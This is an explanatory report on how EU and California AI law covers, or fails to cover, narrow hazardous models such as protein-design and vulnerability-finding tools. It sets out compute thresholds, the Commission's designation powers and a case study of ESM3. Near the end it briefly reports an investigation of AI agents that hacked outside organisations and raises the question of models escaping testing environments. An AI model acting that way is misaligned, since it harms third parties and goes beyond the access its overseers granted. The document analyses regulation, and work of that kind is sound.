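# Powers to designate hazardous narrow AI models, and catch-all clauses that could reach them

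## How AI laws decide which models they cover

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts using training data until the model does some task well. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government and several US states have written rules for the most powerful models. These rules typically make a developer assess a model for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans or report accidents. No legislature has wanted to impose such duties on everyone who trains a model, including simple ones such as spam filters, so each law has a test for which models it covers. Lawmakers mostly use three tests: how much computation went into training, how general the model's abilities are, and whether its intended use appears on a list.

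A narrow model is an AI model built for one field, such as protein design or finding software flaws, however capable it is in that field. Some narrow models could help a person do serious harm and still meet none of the three tests. A legislature can prepare for this by letting an authority name a particular model that the rules will then cover, which is called designation, or by writing a catch-all clause, which is broad enough to cover things the law doesn't list. Whether a law covers narrow models in either way depends on its wording, especially how it uses the three tests.

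### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Regulators mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP), the kind of arithmetic that computers do on numbers with a fractional part. For many large language models, a developer can estimate the total from two figures:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments or other small units that make up the training data. For each parameter, running a token through the model takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens,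 which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method so long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The statutes count the total number of operations used to train a model, which is easy to confuse with the number performed per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, spells out "FLOPs" as operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 530,000 of these chips for a week.

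California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public collection of AI legislation). The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. If it also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Using public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

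Compute thresholds appeal to legislators for practical reasons. More compute has tended to bring more ability in general-purpose models, as Heim and Koessler note. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves small firms alone, and a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in the state's act, it must consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators depend on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical check in any jurisdiction it compared.

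A model that falls below the line is not necessarily safe. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a legislature may fairly draw a bright line to spare small companies or to concentrate enforcement, but should not mistake that choice for a risk assessment. California's legislature found in its act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. A year earlier, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and warned that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds as a first filter, but they accept that some low-compute models could present significant risks and expect other regulation to deal with part of that problem.

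### Generality

California's act applies its compute test only to "foundation models," which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that only designs proteins would therefore fall outside the act even if it took 10^27 operations to train.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter of duties that applies only to general-purpose AI models. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The last criterion largely explains why the Act uses generality, because a company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model needs to know what that model can and cannot do, and a problem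 in the model can spread to every product that relies on it.

Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission also relies on compute here. As a first indication, its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Language counts because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets the criterion but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A weather or chess model of the same size does not meet it, because it can't generate these outputs. A model below the compute threshold could still count as general-purpose if it had an exceptional range of abilities.

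Heavier duties, including model evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class once its training passes 10^25 operations. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. Under that definition, a narrow model cannot pose a systemic risk, however it is used.

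### Listed uses

A separate part of the AI Act disregards both size and generality. It deals with AI systems, the working software that people use, and classes a system as high-risk if its use is on a list. The list, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that filters job applications is on the list however small the model behind it. (Systems that are safety components of certain products, or are such products themselves, come in by another route.)

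Lawmakers listed uses because a technique that is harmless in one setting can do serious harm in another. *Recital 52*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs (as published at ai-act-law.eu), ties the high-risk class to a system's intended purpose, the severity and probability of the harm, and "specifically pre-defined areas".

Intended purpose means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well enough for recruitment software, because the seller has to tell customers what the product is for, but it works badly for misuse, which no developer advertises. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the entries in Annex III depend on what a system is intended to do. Halstead raises this objection in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* and adds the simpler one that biological weapons capability is not among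 the listed areas.

### Two narrow models that miss all three tests

RFdiffusion, a protein design model from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, is a biological AI model, trained mainly on biological data to do biological tasks. It generates structures for proteins that do not exist in nature. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) observes that molecules designed with such tools could become medicines or new materials, but could also harm people, animals or plants. Because a design alone injures nobody, several protein designers argue that the hazard begins only when somebody makes the molecule. Specialists disagree about how much danger today's models add.

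RFdiffusion produces neither language nor images, all its tasks belong to one science, and Annex III does not list biological design. Its training compute is also low. When Halstead wrote, a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Only three publicly known models appeared to exceed that threshold, and RFdiffusion was not one of them. No biological tool had reached 10^25 operations. Halstead considers it an open question how well compute tracks ability or risk in these tools. A future model that combined a biological tool with a language model, however, would count as general-purpose.

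A hypothetical cyber model might have 3 billion parameters and be trained on 2 trillion tokens of program code, solely to find exploitable flaws. The formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^22 operations. That is about a third of the EU's indicative figure for generality, and California's threshold is nearly 2,800 times higher. The Commission counts code as text, so a bigger version that wrote code could pass 10^23 operations and meet the EU's indicative criterion. But if it only did well at finding flaws, it would still not count as general-purpose, for the same reason as the transcription model. Annex III mentions critical infrastructure, but only for systems intended as safety components in running it.

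Finding software flaws is hazardous because intruders can use them to break in, although maintainers can also repair them. The best-known evidence of what AI can do in this field comes from a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Mythos. According to CSIS, the model reportedly identified thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. A small specialist model might be far less capable, but it might gain some of this skill through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model need not count towards the small model's total.

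Many narrow models also have open weights, meaning that their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on a private machine, train it further and remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the parameters and sells access through an online interface can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Rivera concludes that there is no effective way to monitor or control use after an open release. Halstead reports that the vast majority of leading biological tools have open weights.

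### Powers that reach past the tests

Four kinds of legal power can extend a law to a model that its ordinary tests leave out.

Designation is an official decision that brings a named model or developer under rules that did not apply to it automatically. In September 2023, for instance, the European Commission designated six technology companies as "gatekeepers", which subjected them to special competition duties. An authority can single out a particular model or developer, but only within the class that the statute defines. The Commission's designation power under the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, so the Commission would have difficulty using it on a protein model.

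An authority with the power to amend a threshold or list can change the rule for everyone at once. The US Attorney General, for example, can add a drug to the federal schedules of controlled substances without a new act of Congress, and the European Commission can revise the AI Act's computing threshold in a similar way. California's legislators kept this decision for themselves, replacing the state Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). Changing a computing threshold may not affect whether narrow models are covered. If California lowered its threshold to 10^22 operations, a model that only designs proteins would still fall outside the law because it is not a foundation model.

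A catch-all clause covers unlisted items that meet a general test, such as a risk of use in weapons. Under such clauses in export law, an ordinary industrial valve needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. In theory, a catch-all is the best fit for a new kind of model, because nobody has to foresee the model for the clause to cover it. However, the developer has to judge whether the clause applies, and may have little information to base that on.

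An emergency order suspends or restricts a model for a limited time because of an imminent danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration used such an order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes. Because these orders are temporary, lasting duties to test or report need another legal basis.

Statutes mix these powers, and two powers with the same name can differ a great deal in practice, so it helps to put the same questions to each:

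- What can the power reach? Some wording admits a narrow model, and some admits only general-purpose ones.
- What triggers it? The trigger may be a computing figure, an official's judgement of danger, or a capability trigger, which applies when tests or expert findings show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing.
- Who decides, and by what procedure? This includes whether the developer gets a hearing beforehand or an appeal afterwards.
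- What duties follow? They run from filing a report to withdrawing the model.
- Does the power work after the weights are published? An order can bind the developer, and perhaps the websites that host the file, but it cannot call back copies that people have already downloaded.

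## The European Commission's power to designate general-purpose models

The heaviest duties in the AI Act's chapter on models fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under Article 51, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Designation matters more for small models, because the Commission can designate a model trained with far less than 10^25 operations.

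### The high-impact test and the presumption

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The test therefore compares a model with the most advanced ones and doesn't measure how dangerous it is. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects the standard to change as models improve and doesn't tie it to a fixed level of ability. A model with a worrying skill could therefore stop meeting the standard without changing, because other models had become more advanced.

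Article 51 calls for technical tools, indicators and benchmarks to make this comparison, but the only figure it gives is the presumption's threshold of 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, lawmakers regarded compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act entered into force, and wanted benchmarks to supplement it later.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies book computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. On the Commission's reading, until it adopts further benchmarks, the duty applies only when a provider passes 10^25 operations or heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Providers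 below the threshold therefore mostly have nothing to report, and the Commission would probably have to find out by other means if one of their general-purpose models was unusually capable for its size.

### Designation, with or without an alert

Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk when the provider has not notified the Commission. The *Recital 113* page from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya shows that lawmakers also had in mind models whose capabilities had gone unnoticed. If a provider has broken its duty to notify, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the high-impact test, and the Commission may also fine the provider.

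Under Article 52(4), the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model that falls below the training-compute threshold for presuming systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. The duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the power exists because a model below the threshold could still pose systemic risks.

The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure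 to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the members, or 31 if every seat is filled.

An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers to assess the matter, after informing the board on which the member states sit. It does not oblige the Commission to designate a model. The panel has some expertise relevant to hazardous models, since the Commission lists misuse and cyber offence among its members' fields. But both grounds for an alert concern general-purpose models. If the panel's members became worried about a protein design tool, they could raise it in their advice to the Commission, but they could not issue a qualified alert about it.

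### The criteria in Annex XIII

Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, from a compliance firm, reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission must take into account.

| Criterion | Does it depend on training compute? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes, as a factor in the compute formula |
| Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Size does, quality does not |
| Compute used for training, or estimated cost, time or energy | Yes |
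| Types of input and output, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type, and specific kinds such as biological sequences | No |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks without extra training, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | No |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | No |
| Number of registered end-users | No |

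Four of the seven criteria do not depend on compute, and neither does data quality. More compute usually brings better test results, but a well-trained small model can also score highly. The annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum for any of them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a low compute figure counts against designation but does not rule it out.

The criteria fit some hazards better than others. None of them mentions a particular harm, such as help with making a weapon. Results from tests for such harms would have to count as evaluations of capabilities, and the Commission would still need to find the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It is unclear whether matching those models in one dangerous field would be enough. The criteria on reach won't help much with open-weight models, because people can download them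 without registering. A tool used by a few hundred specialists would also score low on reach, however much damage one of them could do with it.

The Commission can change the criteria by delegated act, which amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to specify and update Annex XIII, and Article 51(3) covers the thresholds and benchmarks. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within three months (they can extend this to six). It could, for example, add scores on tests of hacking ability to Annex XIII.

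The Commission could also change the threshold of 10^25 operations, though the Act gives reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so models of middling ability may soon pass 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it. The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still had the original number.

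Neither power lets the Commission change the definition of a general-purpose model. Even if it rewrote the annex so that biological sequences outweighed every other criterion, it could still designate only general-purpose models.

### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider that notifies the Commission can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission advises it to submit benchmark results or forecasts, along with details of the model's architecture and training. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the class, because it considers them a way of managing a risk that the model still poses.

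Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision so that it can respond, and the provider may see the Commission's file. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it notifies the provider, but it may still designate the same model later under Annex XIII.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) has a narrower remedy. After six months, it may request a reassessment based on "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It could show, for instance, that newer models are now far more capable than its own, but it could not use this procedure to argue that the Commission got the facts wrong at the start. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

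An argument that the original decision was mistaken belongs in court. Under the EU treaties, a company can ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, normally within two months of being notified. A provider that waited for the six-month reassessment would therefore miss the deadline for challenging the designation. Companies have already brought such cases against designations under other EU laws. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

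The guidelines describe a hearing before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, but not before it designates a model under Article 52(4). The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken, so the Commission would presumably have to offer a hearing before a designation too.

### The duties that follow, and how the Commission enforces them

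Any provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page sets out in full. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
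- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may stem from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by other adequate means. The Act exempts many open-source models from some of the paperwork, but a provider loses that exemption once its model enters the systemic-risk class. If a small open model were designated, its provider would go directly from needing only a copyright policy and a training summary to having to meet the full set of safety duties.

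The Commission could designate models from August 2025 but could not enforce the duties for another year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now request information, evaluate models and demand corrective measures, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

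The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the strongest of these powers. The Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. It may also request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

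In July 2026 the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), under which it may order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a general-purpose model off the market. The Commission may order them only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The measures resemble an emergency order, although the regulation sets no maximum duration. The Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had complied with every duty.

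The same regulation lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for its evaluations. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In fining proceedings, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing.

Withdrawal or recall can be effective for a model that runs only on the provider's servers, but does little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

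### Use of the powers up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no decision designating a model below 10^25 operations is known, and neither is any copy of the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. The Commission could have made a decision without announcing it, because the duty to publish makes allowance for trade secrets and other confidential business information.

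The AI Office has concentrated on large general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One question in that case is whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. This also matters for designation, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

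The scientific panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel also discussed the scope of its first work on cyber risks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions neither a qualified alert nor a designation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip into January, according to a summary of its story in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

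Perhaps the Commission had made no designations because the panel had existed for less than six months and the presumption already covers the models that use the most compute. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would weigh the Annex XIII criteria against one another, or how much evidence it would want before designating a smaller model.

### Why designation stops at general-purpose models

Article 51, which classifies models, and Article 52(4), which allows the Commission to designate them, both refer to "a general-purpose AI model". The heading of Annex XIII is also limited to general-purpose models. The Commission therefore has to establish that a model is general-purpose before it considers the criteria.

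The annex's mention of biological sequences is the best textual argument for a wider reading, because it may mean lawmakers thought that models that take in or produce protein and DNA sequences could belong to the class. But the mention is useful even under a narrower reading. A large language model that also reads and writes DNA is general-purpose, and its skill with sequences is a good reason to examine it more closely. The annex is also a weak basis for widening the definition of a general-purpose model, since it helps the Commission choose among models that already meet that definition. The Commission's own indicative test for generality mentions language, images and video, but not biological sequences.

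The Commission therefore cannot designate RFdiffusion, the protein design model, unless skill across several tasks within one science counts as generality. It also cannot designate the hypothetical cyber model with 3 billion parameters that is good only at finding software flaws. Even if the panel's experts tested that model and found it better at breaking into hospital networks than any general-purpose model, the Commission could not apply Annex XIII to it, although the finding would be relevant to the annex's benchmark criterion.

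The Commission could also have difficulty designating models from university laboratories, because the Act's rules on models apply to those supplied on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free. When the Commission set its indicative figure for generality, it excluded several models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models that should be in scope. A laboratory that published a hazardous model purely for other scientists could argue that it had never put the model on the market.

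Designation is clearly useful for models between these narrow ones and the frontier. Suppose a language model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations writes, reasons and programs well, and evaluators find it as capable as the leading models, including at attacking computer networks. Its training compute is below the presumption's threshold, so its provider has no duty to notify the Commission. But the model is general-purpose, so the Commission could designate it based on the evaluations alone, even if it had few users.

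### Cyber models built on a general-purpose model

A developer can build a cyber model by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further on specialised data, in this case program code and reports of software flaws. The resulting model may have the same legal status as the original, depending largely on who fine-tunes it and how much compute they use.

If the original provider makes the cyber version, or has someone make it on its behalf, the European Commission treats the work as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company with a systemic-risk model therefore keeps its duties when it releases a specialised version under a new name, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

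An outside developer, which the Commission calls a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. As an indication, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original:

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier crosses this line, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, and no designation is necessary. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

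For example, by the formula, training an original model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 6 × 10^24. Fine-tuning all the parameters on 50 billion tokens of code and flaw reports would take 6 × 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. The modifier would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider by this measure. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

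The measure is a poor guide to hazard, since a developer can remove safeguards or improve one dangerous capability with very little extra training. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider is largely responsible for anticipating smaller modifications in its risk assessment. That is reasonable when customers fine-tune a model through the provider's own interface, because the provider can refuse the job. If the weights are open, the provider can anticipate the modification but cannot prevent it.

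The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a light modification had changed a model's capabilities significantly and made the modifier a provider. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the modifier would have relied on a published figure, and the Commission has assured developers that most fine-tuning will not make them subject to the provider duties.

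A modifier can also push a smaller model over the threshold. Suppose a company starts from an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold for the presumption, and adds 3 × 10^24 of its own. It has used more than a third of the original compute, so it counts as a provider. The Commission includes the compute used to train the existing weights in the new model's total, which comes to 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

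These rules still apply only if the modified model is general-purpose. A language model usually keeps much of its general ability after fine-tuning, so a version fine-tuned for hacking would normally qualify. If the model had lost that ability, the modifier could argue that it no longer meets the definition, and the Commission would then have to test it on ordinary tasks as well as on hacking.

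## ESM3, a protein design model, tested against the EU definition

ESM3 is a family of protein models that the US company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024. It does more kinds of work than RFdiffusion, and its largest version took more than 10^23 operations to train. It is therefore more likely than most biological AI models to count as general-purpose, and two analyses of the AI Act use it as their test case. Its status may depend on whether skill at several tasks within one science can count as generality.

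### What ESM3 does and how people get it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Many protein models handle one step, such as predicting the shape from the chain, while ESM3 handles sequence, structure and function together. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers convert all three into symbols called tokens. Each position in the chain has one token for its amino acid, another for the local shape and several for keywords about its function. In training, the developers hide a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.

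Users design proteins in much the same way, by filling in the parts they want and leaving the rest blank for the model to complete. Hayes and colleagues, for example, gave ESM3 the active site of trypsin, a digestive enzyme, and asked it to make the protein a third shorter. The model cut the protein from 223 amino acids to 150 and, according to structure predictions, kept the active site intact.

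The developers have also tested some designs in the laboratory. Biohub's *ESM3* page describes using the model to design a green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. The developers made 96 candidates, found a dim one very different from anything in nature, used the model to improve it and made 96 more. The best was about as bright as natural versions, although only 58% of its sequence matches the closest known fluorescent protein.

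ESM3 comes in three sizes, with about 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale offered all three through an online interface and published the weights of a separate small version, ESM3-open. According to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the open version has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

In November 2025 the company's team joined Biohub, a non-profit medical research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The company's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, announced the move in *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025). Biohub now runs the interface. It restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, but researchers can request wider access.

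Filters of this kind don't work on weights that people run on their own machines, so the developers changed the training data for ESM3-open. They removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled those of viruses or of organisms on a US list of dangerous agents, and 9,462 of the model's 68,103 function keywords. In a test of predicting how mutations change viral proteins, ESM3-open's predictions had a correlation of 0.17 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.28 for a small model without the filtering (Hayes, 2025, supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*). ESM3-open did no better than a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another. On other proteins the score barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Someone with viral data could still train the open model further and might recover some of the lost ability.

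### How much compute each size took

The two analyses disagree about which version of ESM3 exceeds the EU's indicative figure of 10^23 operations. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, put the smallest model at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, puts the largest at about 10^24.

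Hopkins is right. Hayes and colleagues give the figure of 1.07 × 10^24 for ESM3 "at its largest scale", and the supplement lists the compute for each size. The formula 6 × P × D gives almost the same results:

| Size | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | Operations reported | 6 × P × D | Relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 1/37 |
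| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 1/4 |
| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^24 | 10.7 times |

The row for the small model shows its longer training run, which lasted 200,000 steps, the same number as for ESM3-open. Training a model of that size with 1.07 × 10^24 operations would have required about 127 trillion tokens, roughly 400 times as many as the small model was trained on. The often-quoted figure of 771 billion tokens counts only the unique tokens in the training data, and the large model was trained on many of them more than once. Training the small model once on each unique token would have taken only 6.5 × 10^21 operations.

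The mistake matters because Qureshi and colleagues chose to study ESM3-open, reasoning that a malicious person could copy it most easily. They conclude that it exceeds the Commission's compute figure tenfold and fails only on language. It actually falls short of the compute figure by a factor of 37, so it fails both criteria. If the Commission changed only the language criterion, the definition would cover the large model, which people use through a filtered interface, but not ESM3-open, which anyone can download.

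That would not be true of every open protein model. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reported that a release on 27 May 2026 included a newer protein language model. The largest version, with 6 billion parameters, took 2.37 × 10^23 operations to train, according to Biohub's *ESMC* page. Biohub has published that version's weights.

### Article 3(63) and its recitals

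ESM3 clearly meets one part of the definition in Article 3(63), suitability for downstream systems, since laboratories can build its predictions into software that ranks or screens candidate proteins. It is harder to say whether it has "significant generality" and a wide enough range of tasks, because the Act doesn't define the term or specify whether all the tasks may come from one field.

Qureshi and colleagues count five tasks for ESM3: generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence to fit a given structure, labelling functions and improving a design in steps. The large version of ESM3 is competent at several of these. On one standard test of structure prediction, it scored 0.880 out of 1, between the specialised models ESMFold (0.861) and AlphaFold2 (0.903). In a design test, the model had to arrange a few specified amino acids around a small molecule. After fine-tuning,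 the large version solved 65.5% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 47.6% for RFdiffusion.

A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters solved only 18.8%. Qureshi and colleagues write that the core functionality is the same in all three sizes. The three sizes do attempt the same kinds of task, but some perform them better than others. Since the Act requires competence, this is another obstacle to classifying ESM3-open as general-purpose.

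Recital 98 gives the best support for a broad reading of the Act. It treats a model as sufficiently general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the right answers come from the training data itself, as with ESM3's hidden symbols. All three sizes of ESM3 have more than a billion parameters, so even ESM3-open could qualify. But recitals only help courts to interpret an EU law and cannot override its articles. Taken literally, Recital 98 would also make a large self-supervised weather model general-purpose, even if it could only forecast the weather.

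Recital 99 points the other way, because its examples of flexible content are text, audio, images and video, though it does not exclude other kinds of output. Recital 110 mentions chemical and biological risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons. Qureshi and colleagues infer from this that lawmakers were thinking beyond models that use human language. That's possible, but a chatbot that coaches a novice through laboratory work also lowers those barriers, so the recital makes sense on a narrow reading too.

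### What the guidelines add

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are less favourable to ESM3 than the Act is. The large model passes the compute part of the indicative test in paragraph 17. Whether it also generates language depends on what the Commission means by "language".

The Commission explains in paragraph 19 why it chose language, adding that "[n]o other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It also describes speech as a type of audio that can carry language, which suggests that it had human language in mind.

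Qureshi and colleagues state that ESM3 takes no human-language input at all. This is not quite right, because its function keywords are English terms such as "hydrolase", which the model can both take as input and predict. But the keywords come from a fixed vocabulary, and ESM3 can't combine them into sentences or use them to answer a question, so a developer could reasonably regard them as labels.

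The guidelines' examples also weigh against ESM3 meeting the definition. They exclude models trained specifically for chess, weather or modelling "physical systems". A folding protein is a physical system, though the Commission may have meant engineering simulations. The examples also exclude a model that sings lyrics if, like the transcription model, it does little else well.

Paragraph 20 contains the exception for models that fail the indicative test but have an unusual range of abilities. The exception applies to models of any size, so in principle it could cover ESM3-open. But the paragraph repeats the words of Article 3(63) without explaining how to apply them to a model that works in one field.

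### Hopkins's case for a broad reading

Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, offers two ways to bring ESM3's large version into scope.

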